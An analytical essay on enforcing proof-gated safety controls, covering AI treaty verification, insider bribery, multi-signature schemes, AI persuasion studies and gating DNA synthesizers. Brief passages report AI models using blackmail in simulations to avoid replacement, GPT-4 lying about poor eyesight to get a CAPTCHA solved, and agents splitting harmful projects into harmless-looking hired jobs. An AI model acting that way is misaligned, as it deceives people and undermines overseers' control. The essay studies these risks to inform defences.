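Scientists could detect new CFC-11 production from abroad because the gas escapes while factories make foam with it and has no natural source. It also stays in the air for about 50 years, so it spreads around the world and foreign scientists can measure it without anyone's permission. Legal production was close to zero, so a rise in emissions was suspicious. But old foam and refrigerators were still leaking the gas legally, and scientists took about five years to establish that somebody was probably making more.

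### What a data center gives off

Many buildings besides data centers emit heat and draw power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, estimates that a site with computing power equal to 1,000 H100s draws about one megawatt. An outside observer can't identify a site of that size by its power use. The survey cites estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers draw more than a tenth of that power. Large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also draw steady power on this scale. An owner can also hide the power draw by generating electricity on site.

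Infrared images may help identify working data centers, which stay at nearly the same temperature day and night. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data center is running AI. The heat also disappears soon after the owner turns off the chips, whereas CFC-11 from a closed factory stays in the air for decades.

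The biggest difference between computing and CFC-11 is that most computing is legal. CFC-11 would have been much harder to police if millions of factories had been allowed to emit it for approved purposes.

Ungated actuators are even harder to detect. An ungated drone has the same motors as a gated one and makes the same noise. A member state could require gated drones to broadcast a signed identity, so that a drone that wasn't broadcasting one would stand out in its airspace. Nobody could use this method to count ungated drones in a country without the requirement, and a DNA synthesizer in a closed room emits nothing that would help anyone detect it.

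Investigators would therefore depend more on people and paperwork. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests whistleblower programs, records from companies that supply data center equipment, and checking building designs for hidden rooms. Whistleblowers would be useful even if a state split its chips among many small sites. The Khan case supports relying on informants, but it also suggests that they may take years to appear.

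### Draft agreements on AI

Researchers have already drafted treaties that limit AI, though most of them restrict training rather than require gates. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, wrote a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

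The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Within 120 days, members would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and put it in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the approval threshold and two years to reach the ban threshold.

The draft covers existing chips as well as new ones, because old chips stay dangerous even when they are a small share of the total. Scher and colleagues don't think remote monitoring is ready. They expect secure on-chip mechanisms will need another two to five years of development, and would rely on on-site inspectors until then.

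They describe finding 100,000 chips in one place as easy and 10,000 as probably easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Detection would also get harder if research continued, because the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, about 1,200 chips could do in four years what 100,000 do now. The draft therefore restricts AI research as well.

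Countries outside the coalition would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Sales of other chips made on 28-nanometer or finer processes would need authorization. The 90-nanometer microcontroller in a hobby drone would not be restricted. As with the Montreal Protocol, the restrictions give countries a reason to join. Non-members could still rent computing power in monitored data centers. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project.

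Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to give access within 24 hours. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections per country each year. If a country had 1,000 plausible sites and inspectors chose among them at random, they would have a 2% chance each year of visiting the one with a hidden cluster, so they would need good information about where to look.

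A more serious weakness is that an inspection requires consensus in a council whose first members are the United States and China, so as drafted, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the provision is modeled, lets an inspection proceed unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. Yet no country requested such an inspection in that treaty's first 25 years, so a stronger rule might not be used much. The draft partly makes up for the veto by having the United States and China each run their own intelligence effort and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

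Military sites would get more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. This is better than a full exemption, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. They also acknowledge that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years.

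### Where diplomacy stands

In September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). The next day, in a speech to the UN General Assembly, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). At the Security Council that week, China called for shared global governance and the United States again rejected international controls (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed systems that would let states verify one another's commitments (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

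The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, which had six governments and ten companies and remained open to others. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

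The signatories promise common methods for evaluating models, shared warnings about serious incidents, and ways for developers to shut down models under their control. The Dutch and French texts list verification as an urgent priority, while the Canadian text omits the word. None of these commitments limits hardware, provides for inspections or restricts trade with non-signatories. The signatories have some leverage they could use later, because Dutch and Japanese companies make nearly all the lithography machines sold outside China.

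At a summit in Barbados on November 23, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional GPU pools for poorer countries. Such pools would put AI chips in more countries, but a few shared sites would be fairly easy to inspect. Access to them could also reward countries for joining the regime, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did.

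### Proofs from untrusted countries

Goldhaber and Omohundro, who support proof-gated enforcement, call an American pause in AI development unstable because China or others could gain an advantage by speeding up. A commenter objected that even a unilateral pause would buy time and leave fewer people working on dangerous AI. Mandating proof gates raises a similar competitive problem, since companies outside the mandate would avoid its costs and delays.

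Omohundro replies that members can work with outsiders without trusting them, because provable contracts can produce "trusted results from untrusted AGIs running on untrusted hardware in untrusted countries". Suppose a power company in a member state wants new control software. It sends a formal specification to a data center abroad and gets back a program and a proof. A small checker at home confirms that the program meets the specification, even if a hostile AI wrote it on ungated chips.

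Other certificates can show that a computer ran a program correctly or trained a model on the stated data. With a zero-knowledge proof, the foreign company can show this without revealing its code or data. That could make monitoring more acceptable to armies and companies with secrets to protect.

These certificates are valuable, but each covers only the work it describes. If the data center has 10,000 chips and the power company's job occupies 6,000 of them, the proof gives no information about the other 4,000. The owner could be using those to design a virus at the same time. Even if the owner provided certificates for every hour of work on all 10,000 chips, the buyer wouldn't know whether the owner had undeclared chips in another building. Ruling that out would require a complete count of the country's chips, and therefore inspections again.

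Members could also refuse any foreign software or machine that comes without a proof. This would reduce what outsiders earn by ignoring the rules, much as the Montreal Protocol's import ban did. But it would have little effect on a government that wanted ungated AI for its own army, or on an attacker who wasn't trying to sell anything.

Goldhaber and Omohundro hope that governments will eventually sign treaties enforced by hardware. Such hardware could make it much harder for a state to break a promise secretly, but the state would first have to make the promise and allow the hardware in.

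## People who are bribed, coerced, deceived or hired

Even if a state joins the regime, admits inspectors and somehow retires every old machine, people inside it can still help an adversary. Insiders, whose jobs give them authorized access to a safeguard, can misuse that access. Outsiders, who lack such access, can do by hand the tasks that a gated machine would not perform.

Even a perfect proof checker can't constrain the people who set the safety rules or the people hired to do the harmful act themselves. For example, a delivery drone might have to stay out of a zone around a stadium. Someone needs the authority to redraw that zone, if only because stadiums open and close. If an adversary bribes that person to move the zone a mile east, a flight plan over the crowd will have a valid proof, and the checker will be right to accept it. The adversary could also pay someone to carry the package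 into the stadium instead of using the drone.

Insiders differ in how much damage they can do. A maintenance engineer who disconnects a gate affects one machine at a time. A certifier who approves devices without working gates may let thousands into use, and someone who slips a loophole into a widely used rule affects every device that enforces it.

Almost anyone can be an outsider, and some outsiders don't know what they are helping with. In February 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both women said they thought they were working on a prank show. Malaysian prosecutors dropped the murder charges, though one woman pleaded guilty to a lesser offense. Few people would knowingly help start a pandemic at any price, so deception may be more useful than money for the worst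 attacks.

Gates still help against outsiders because people are slower than machines and more likely to reveal the plan. For example, an attacker who needed a thousand drones would find it very difficult to use a thousand porters instead.

### Bribes for phones, data and containers

The lock on a subsidized phone is a little like a gate, since it ties the phone to one network until the carrier authorizes an unlock. Starting in 2012, Muhammad Fahd bribed employees at an AT&T call center in Washington State to unlock phones for customers who weren't eligible. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme* puts the total at 1,900,033 phones and AT&T's loss at about $201.5 million. The insiders received just over $1 million in all, according to a news report quoted in *AT&T Employees Took Bribes to Unlock Smartphones* (Schneier, 2019).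 The bribes were therefore about half a percent of the loss, or roughly 50 cents a phone.

Fahd allegedly bribed AT&T employees to unlock phones, paying one of them $428,500 over five years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019). AT&T introduced a stricter unlocking system in 2013 and dismissed some of the employees involved. Those who remained installed software that let Fahd unlock phones from Pakistan. Prosecutors indicted him in 2017, five years after the first bribes, and a judge later sentenced him to 12 years.

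The bribery at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, ended much sooner. Hackers paid customer support staff in India for account details, then used them to pose as Coinbase employees and trick customers out of their money. Weiss (2025), in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, describes a civil complaint against TaskUs, the contractor that employed the staff. It alleges that the thefts ran from September 2024 to January 2025 and that the hackers paid $200 for each picture of an account. The newsletter writer Molly White notes that such support agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, so 25 pictures would have earned an agent a year's pay.

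TaskUs fired 226 people that January. The complaint alleges that it couldn't tell who was involved, whereas TaskUs says that it found only two thieves. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* says that the company's own monitoring detected the improper access. But support agents look up accounts as part of their job, so each lookup would have seemed as normal as the breaker commands in Kyiv. Coinbase disclosed the theft to the public in May 2025, along with a $20 million ransom demand that it refused to pay. The theft affected more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase's *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports $307 million in related expenses for that quarter. The first publicly reported arrest of a former agent came in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

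Terminals at large European ports had an even simpler check, releasing a shipping container to any driver who had the right reference code. One corrupt person with access to the codes could be enough to give traffickers a container. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported in 2023 that traffickers were getting these codes from corrupt insiders and had used them to move at least 200 tonnes of cocaine through Antwerp and Rotterdam.

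Seizures at Antwerp, Hamburg and Rotterdam have since fallen. Riehle (2026), in *Europol Report Highlights Shift in Maritime Cocaine Trafficking*, attributes this to targeted policing and a partnership between ports and governments. But traffickers have also started to drop cocaine at sea, avoid the big ports and hide it better in industrial machinery, so the fall in seizures isn't good evidence that less cocaine arrives.

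All these cases come from a biased sample, because it includes only bribes that were discovered. They probably overrepresent greedy or careless conspirators, and a careful insider might go undetected for much longer than five years. They also leave out employees who refused, so we can't use them to estimate what share of people would accept a bribe. An AT&T employee may have thought that unlocking phones did little harm, and might well have refused far more money to disable the gate on a DNA synthesizer.

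### Insiders at guarded sites

Nuclear facilities screen their staff much more carefully than call centers do, but Bunn and Sagan (2014) report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They believe insiders were also involved in the remaining thefts, in which nobody had noticed the material was missing. In 1992, a trusted longtime employee stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a plant in Podolsk, Russia. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms, potentially enough for a bomb.

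Some insiders misuse their access without being bribed. Five people died in 2001 after someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Bunn and Sagan think the sender was probably Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at an army biodefense laboratory, who may have wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat and in a vaccine he had helped develop. A gate on the laboratory's equipment would have had to distinguish preparation for the attack from the research the army employed him to do.

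Warning signs are common, but colleagues often ignore them. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97% of the saboteurs had already worried supervisors or coworkers. Detection is harder than that figure makes it look, because many employees who worry their coworkers never sabotage anything. In a clearer failure, a man who worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 told other workers to look out "if a holy war comes", and apparently none of them reported it. Police in Yemen later arrested him over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

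Hiring more guards can make things worse, since guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites in one database.

Certifiers can also cheat without an outside adversary. At Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, the guards' employer earned $2.2 million in bonuses for excellent results in mock attacks. Investigators found in 2004 that its managers had been telling the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. Several participants also said defenders had disabled the sensors that would have recorded them as shot. Companies that inspect gates for a fee would be similarly tempted if their customers or their bonuses depended on good results.

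### Three signatures out of ten

The usual defense is to require several people to approve anything sensitive. Suppose ten people each hold a private signing key, and a gate accepts a new rule only if at least three of them have signed it. If each is corruptible with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that three or more are corruptible is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ − 45p²(1 − p)⁸.

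At p = 5%, the adversary has about a 1.2% chance of corrupting at least three of the ten key holders, compared with 5% for a single person. At p = 50% the chance rises to about 95%, because the adversary needs only three of the ten. The arrangement is safer than relying on one person only if p is below about 13%, and a persuader beyond human skill might raise p a great deal.

Raising the gate's threshold to eight signatures would cut the risk at p = 50% from 95% to about 5%. But any three key holders could then block a change, including an urgent repair to a faulty rule.

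The calculation also assumes that the key holders are independent of one another, which is often false, since they may work for the same employer. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. The engineers and managers who might have objected all depended on the same company, and the secret lasted for years.

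Threats can reach several people at once. The vault at Northern Bank in Belfast opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004, thieves disguised as police officers took the families of two managers hostage, forced the managers to cooperate, and left with £26 million. People may also act together because they share a belief. Bunn and Sagan describe how two of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, both Sikhs, conspired to kill her in 1984 after the army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple.

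Deception can also work on a whole group. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. The criminals could have shown the same fakes to ten people, though they needed to fool only one.

Even an unlikely common cause can raise the risk substantially. Suppose there is a 2% chance that some shared threat, order or belief makes all ten holders corruptible, and that otherwise each is independently corruptible with probability 5%. If the gate requires three signatures, the chance that enough holders are corruptible rises from 1.2% to 3.1%. Requiring five signatures would cut the risk to about 0.006% if there were no common cause, but with one, the risk can't fall below 2% however many signatures the gate requires.

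Regulators could choose key holders from different employers and countries, and delay each change until a month after the last signature. The delay would help against threats, because kidnappers would have to hold several key holders' families for weeks instead of a night. It would also give the other holders time to object. But it would hold up an urgent fix for a month if researchers broke the cryptography in the gates.

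Security planners may not take group corruption seriously enough. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts in which most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together. Yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the insider crimes in one database.

### How far AI can move people

Persuasion needs only a conversation, which AI has made very cheap, whereas bribes cost money and threats usually require some hold over the victim. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 adults in Britain. The strongest models shifted opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, in conversations averaging nine minutes. In one experiment with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month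 later.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Prompting the model to provide facts and evidence worked better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues also raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. The model has 8 billion parameters and would run easily on a gaming card. However, a separate model based on GPT-4o picked the most persuasive of its draft replies, so the whole system wouldn't have fit on a home computer. Better small models may now be able to both write and pick the replies at home.

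These effects don't require superhuman skill. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment with 5,267 people in which a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. AI's advantage is probably that it can hold a separate conversation with each of a million people.

Corrupting an insider means getting someone to act, which is harder than changing their opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can get people to act by asking 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The most successful approach, which let the model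 combine several persuasion techniques, raised it by 23.7 points.

The models that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. The AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, which is worrying for employers with resentful staff. In the study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92% of cases followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or a demotion. An AI that reads what employees post online might quickly find those who have had such setbacks.

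But signing a petition takes a minute and risks nothing. When participants could raise money for the cause by clicking up to 100 times, the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and even that effect lost statistical significance when one popular petition about child poverty was excluded. Participants were also paid to talk to the AI. These results don't provide a value of p for a key holder who could go to prison.

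Recruiting by mass message would also be hard to keep secret. Suppose one employee in 200 would agree to help and one in 20 would report the approach. An AI would have to contact about 139 people to have an even chance of recruiting anyone, and the chance that none of them reported it would be less than one in a thousand. These reports protect an organization only if somebody reads them and warns the rest of the staff. An AI that uses false accounts also loses little when an employee reports one, and can try again under another name.

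AI models may use coercion as well as persuasion. In simulated workplaces, models from several developers have sometimes used blackmail to avoid being replaced.

### AI agents that hire people

An AI can also pay people. In a test that OpenAI described in March 2023, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had poor eyesight. Researchers had helped it with some of the steps. In 2025 Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model could pay staff of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, by the hour to restock the shelves. The shop lost money, but the staff did the physical work.

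RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks such as collecting a package or attending a meeting. Tens of thousands of people offered their services within days, but there were far fewer jobs at first. A Wired reporter who signed up that month earned nothing and found that some of the jobs were publicity for AI companies.

An agent with money can use the same job sites and delivery services as everyone else, so it doesn't need a special website. Fahd first approached an AT&T employee through Facebook under a false name, and an AI could do that too.

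Regulators face a harder problem when an agent divides a harmful project into jobs that each look harmless. One person rents a storage unit, another collects a parcel, and a third leaves the parcel somewhere. Job sites, like banks, could put a gate on their own servers and refuse agents with no record of where they came from. But to refuse dangerous jobs in advance, sites would have to recognize dangerous combinations of jobs. Those jobs might be spread over several sites, none of which would have all the information.

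### Letting people define the loop

The proponents expected much of this, and it is one reason they want provable contracts. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that giving small groups too much power makes them targets. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro criticizes the common proposal to keep "humans in the loop", in which a person approves an AI's actions. He argues that people think too slowly and take in too little information to control a complex AI this way, and that the job makes them targets too. He would rather have "Humans-Define-the-Loop", in which people set the rules in advance and provable contracts apply them.

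This would have helped in several of the cases above. If AT&T's system had required proof that the customer had finished paying, bribed call-center staff would have had nothing to sell. Coinbase could have let support staff open a customer's record only after that customer had asked for help. The attackers might then have corrupted whoever maintains the payment or help records, but there are fewer of those people and employers can watch them more closely. Attackers also have little reason to threaten an operator who can't override a rule.

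Tegmark and Omohundro still want people to write the rules, with help from AI. Omohundro suggests that organizations such as NIST could write contracts for many users to share. But in 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have built in a secret way to predict its output. The security company RSA kept it as the default in one of its products until 2013. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to use it, though RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

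Through public review, outsiders found the flaw within about a year, but the product stayed in use for six more. A formal safety rule would also be long. According to Omohundro, formal versions of texts are typically 4 to 10 times as long as the originals, so a 50-page regulation would become 200 to 500 pages. AI would probably do most of the translation and much of the checking, and reviewers would do well to use several unrelated models in case one had inserted a loophole.

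An attacker could also deceive the people who maintain the proof checker and the software around it. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer investigating logins that took half a second too long discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. A contributor called Jia Tan had added the back door after spending more than two years earning the trust of the tool's overworked volunteer maintainer. A 300-line checker is much easier to inspect than XZ Utils, but the software that delivers its updates may not be.

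People who certify and repair devices need physical access to them. If a technician replaces a sensor, the gate will act on whatever the new sensor reports, and many old plants also have hand controls that no gate covers. Seals are weak protection against tampering. Bunn and Sagan cite a test of 120 types of security seal in which testers defeated every one undetected, in about five minutes on average. Hardware that erases its keys when opened should be much harder to defeat, but maintenance engineers need a legitimate way to open it, and that procedure would be valuable to an adversary.

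Finally, people would vote on changes to the contracts. A small committee has the same weaknesses as the ten key holders. A large electorate is harder to bribe or threaten but easier to reach with persuasive AI, which the experiments suggest could plausibly move voters by a few points. Designers would also have to keep the votes secret and give voters no proof of how they voted, since a briber could demand to see that proof before paying.

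Tegmark and Omohundro don't claim to have solved this. They list governance among their open research problems, warn that companies have become better at capturing their regulators, and accept that technical safety work won't be enough if the first company to build superintelligence takes over its government. Their reply helps, because a few slow, public decisions are easier to guard than millions of daily approvals, but each of those decisions is worth far more to an adversary than one call-center employee's cooperation.

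Defining the loop does much less to address the risk from outsiders. A courier told that a vial contains a laboratory sample can carry it onto a train without needing authorization from any machine. A gate on the equipment that made the vial's contents could still have stopped the attack earlier.

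## Starting with the most dangerous machines

The proponents' main practical answer to the objection is to gate a few kinds of very dangerous machine first and leave the rest for later. This relies on differences like the one between carrying a vial, which almost anyone can do, and making a dangerous virus to put in it, which few machines can do.

Tegmark and Omohundro list nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, followed by the GPUs that run AGIs, the factories that make those GPUs, and the factories' supply chains. Controlling the GPU sector would also let governments limit how fast frontier AI advances. The rules would be "risk-commensurate", which presumably means that a toaster would need a much weaker proof than a laboratory, or none.

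Omohundro has since argued online that coarse constraints are enough to prevent existential disasters, though people will eventually want finer ones. He expects the first rules to be machine-checkable versions of rules people already follow, such as those for American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A coarse rule for a nuclear missile might require valid codes from two authorized officers before launch, but no proof that the launch is justified.

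Coarse rules still depend on people to fill in the details. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat a claim that the code meant to prevent unauthorized US missile launches was "00000000" for 15 years. The Air Force denies this, but a gate would have accepted that code like any other.

### Four questions about a machine

Tegmark and Omohundro don't explain where machines that aren't on their list belong. Regulators could consider how bad the worst outcome would be, how many units and owners there are, how easily an attacker could use something else, and how much the gates would cost.

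Let p be the yearly chance that somebody attempts the worst outcome with a given kind of machine, D the damage, and s the chance that the attacker could do the same damage some other way. Working gates on every unit then prevent expected damage of p × D × (1 − s) a year. If there are N units and each gate costs c and lasts T years, the damage prevented per dollar is

p × D × (1 − s) × T / (N × c).

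Suppose a gate costs $5,000 for each of 10,000 DNA synthesizers and $100 for each of 1.5 billion road vehicles. Gating the synthesizers would cost $50 million, and gating the vehicles would cost $150 billion, or 3,000 times as much. Nobody can estimate p or D well for an engineered pandemic, but a factor of 3,000 leaves a lot of room for error. Substitution matters just as much. If attackers have a 95% chance of finding another way, gates prevent only 5% of the expected damage.

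The formula assumes that every machine is gated. If an attacker needs only one machine, gating 90% of them may provide much less than 90% of the benefit. This is another reason to start with machines that are few in number.

| Machine | Worst outcome | Units and owners | Substitutes | Cost of gating | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Hundreds of millions of deaths or more | About 12,000, nine states | Almost none | Small beside the weapon's price, but owners would resist | First, if the owners agree |
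| DNA synthesizers | A pandemic that kills millions | Probably a few hundred providers at most, thousands of benchtop machines | Other laboratory methods, which take skill | Low for providers and new machines, higher for old ones | First |
| Frontier data centers | Loss of control over a very capable AI | Hundreds of large sites, few owners | Poor for training, good for running finished models | High in total, small beside construction costs | First or second |
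| Grid controls | Weeks without power across a region | Tens of thousands of US substations, thousands of owners | Physical attack on the same equipment | Moderate, since each site needs its own rules | Second, largest sites first |
| Drones | Dozens of deaths from one, far more from a swarm | Millions, mostly small owners | Home-built drones | Low for new ones | Third |
| Ordinary vehicles | Dozens of deaths from one, perhaps thousands from a hijacked fleet | About 1.5 billion | Any older vehicle | Very high in total | Last, except for servers that control fleets |

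These entries are rough judgments, but they support most of Tegmark and Omohundro's order. Nuclear weapons fit it least well. Their owners would be unlikely to let outsiders install hardware in them, and a gate that failed shut could stop a state from retaliating, which would make the gate a target. Many of these weapons also have coded locks already. An early regime would probably make more progress with DNA synthesis and with AI processors, whose factories all depend on one company's lithography machines.

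### How power companies rank equipment

North American power companies already rank their computer systems by the damage an attacker could do with them. NERC, the continent's grid reliability organization, sets binding security standards known as CIP, which divide these systems into high, medium and low impact. The standards cover a device only if its failure or misuse could harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. Owners can't exempt it by pointing to a backup, which makes sense because an attacker could disable both.

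Control centers that run large regions are rated high impact. Systems that could take out 1,500 megawatts of generation at one plant are medium impact, as are those at substations of 500 kilovolts or more. Everything else on the high-voltage grid is low impact. Owners of high- and medium-impact systems have to meet detailed requirements on staff, software updates and network connections, while low-impact systems have far fewer requirements.

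A fixed threshold affects how people build control systems. If four equal units in a 2,000-megawatt plant share one system, that system is medium impact. If the owner gives each unit a separate system, all four are low impact. The separation does improve security, because one intrusion now reaches only 500 megawatts. But if the four systems run the same software, a single flaw could still stop the whole plant.

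The US government's Idaho National Laboratory has a method, consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, that starts from the damage instead of the equipment. A company first lists the few events that would cripple it and scores them by factors such as how far the damage would spread and how long it would last. Engineers then trace the systems, suppliers and people involved in each event and work out how an attacker would cause it. Finally, they look for a change that would prevent the event even if the attacker controlled the computers.

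That change is sometimes mechanical. If a generator suddenly disconnects from the grid while steam keeps flowing, its turbine can speed up until it breaks apart. The traditional safeguard is a weight inside the shaft, held in by a spring. The outward force on the weight grows with the square of the speed, so at 110% of normal speed it is 21% higher, which is enough to overcome the spring. The weight then pops out and trips a lever that shuts off the steam. No command over the network can change the spring. Many plants have replaced these weights with electronic sensors, which are easier to test, but an attacker may be able to reprogram them.

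A simple mechanical safeguard, such as a spring, needs no proof or certificate, and engineers can often fit one to older machines. It is probably better than a proof gate where the hazard has one simple physical limit. It wouldn't help with a DNA synthesizer, which performs much the same steps whether the sequence is harmless or deadly.

### When small devices add up

Regulators who rank machines one at a time could miss a catastrophe that an attacker causes with many low-priority devices. In 2018 Soltan, Mittal and Poor of Princeton University simulated an attacker switching on many hijacked home appliances at once. In their model of the Polish grid at its summer peak, a 1% jump in demand led to failures that cut off 86% of demand. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in 2019 that real grids have automatic protections that would usually prevent such an attack from causing a total blackout.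 The danger looks smaller than the first simulation suggested. But the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has concluded that a coordinated attack on many low-impact systems could affect a wide area, and has written stricter rules for them.

Regulators could rank a system by everything a single command can reach. If a manufacturer's server controls 100,000 home car chargers of 7 kilowatts each, it can switch 700 megawatts, so the server would need a gate even though no single charger would. The same rule would cover carmakers' servers. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the mobile network. The company also blocked that route within the network, which protected the vehicles before their owners had done anything.

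Gating the most dangerous machines first fails if the attacker owns the devices used in the attack. In June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks inside Russia and hit strategic bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. Less dangerous machines can therefore damage the most dangerous ones. Gates on the bombers would not have stopped the attack, so the most dangerous equipment still needs ordinary physical protection.

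### What a rule for DNA would have to say

A DNA synthesizer scores well on all four questions, but a gate needs a rule to check. Hatfield-Dodds complains that nobody can define "safe for humans", and part of the problem is missing knowledge. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says about 40% of human RNA is still unknown, and he thinks the proof would also require quantum chemistry. Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require a physical simulation of a whole human body over years. In 2022, researchers managed to simulate about 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

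*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a safety rule can be conservative instead of precise. It suggests that a computer could guarantee that a virus won't infect people by checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells. The computer would model only a patch of membrane about 100 nanometers in radius and test whether the viral protein could help the virus get in. The virus would pass if no pair allowed entry.

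This is a much smaller problem than simulating a body, but the rule would refuse a lot of useful work. Human cells have roughly 2,900 kinds of surface protein. If the model wrongly raised an alarm for one harmless pair in 1,000, independently each time, the chance of refusing a single harmless protein would be

1 − 0.999²⁹⁰⁰,

or more than 90%. To refuse only 5% of harmless proteins, it could raise a false alarm for no more than about one pair in 57,000. The post accepts that the rule would block some helpful gene therapies. It proposes preparing antibodies against the proteins that fail and refusing only those that no antibody could neutralize. It also concedes that all this is too hard at present. The entry test would not cover toxins or crop diseases either, so those would need rules of their own.

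Omohundro's coarse version is easier. A government body or a research committee would cryptographically sign each approved sequence, and the synthesizer would refuse to make anything unsigned. The gate checks only the signature, without analyzing the biology. People or screening software would still have to decide what to sign, which could be slow because researchers often order DNA sequences that nobody has made before.

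Regulators could also forbid any sequence that matches a list of known dangers. Screening software already does something close to this, and the rule would not be especially hard to write formally. A proof could show that the software had compared the whole order with the current list, but not that the list was complete. The critics are therefore right about the ambitious rule, but the narrower rules are feasible and would stop some attacks, though they offer less protection against a new pathogen that an AI designs from scratch.

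### The DNA rules in force

There is no complete register of companies that sell synthetic DNA. Industry estimates put one consortium's share of the market at about 80%, and its members have agreed to screen orders and customers. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, from June 2026, says many of the largest providers already screen and record orders voluntarily. Its signatories want the law to require both, partly because records help investigators trace an order that got past screening.

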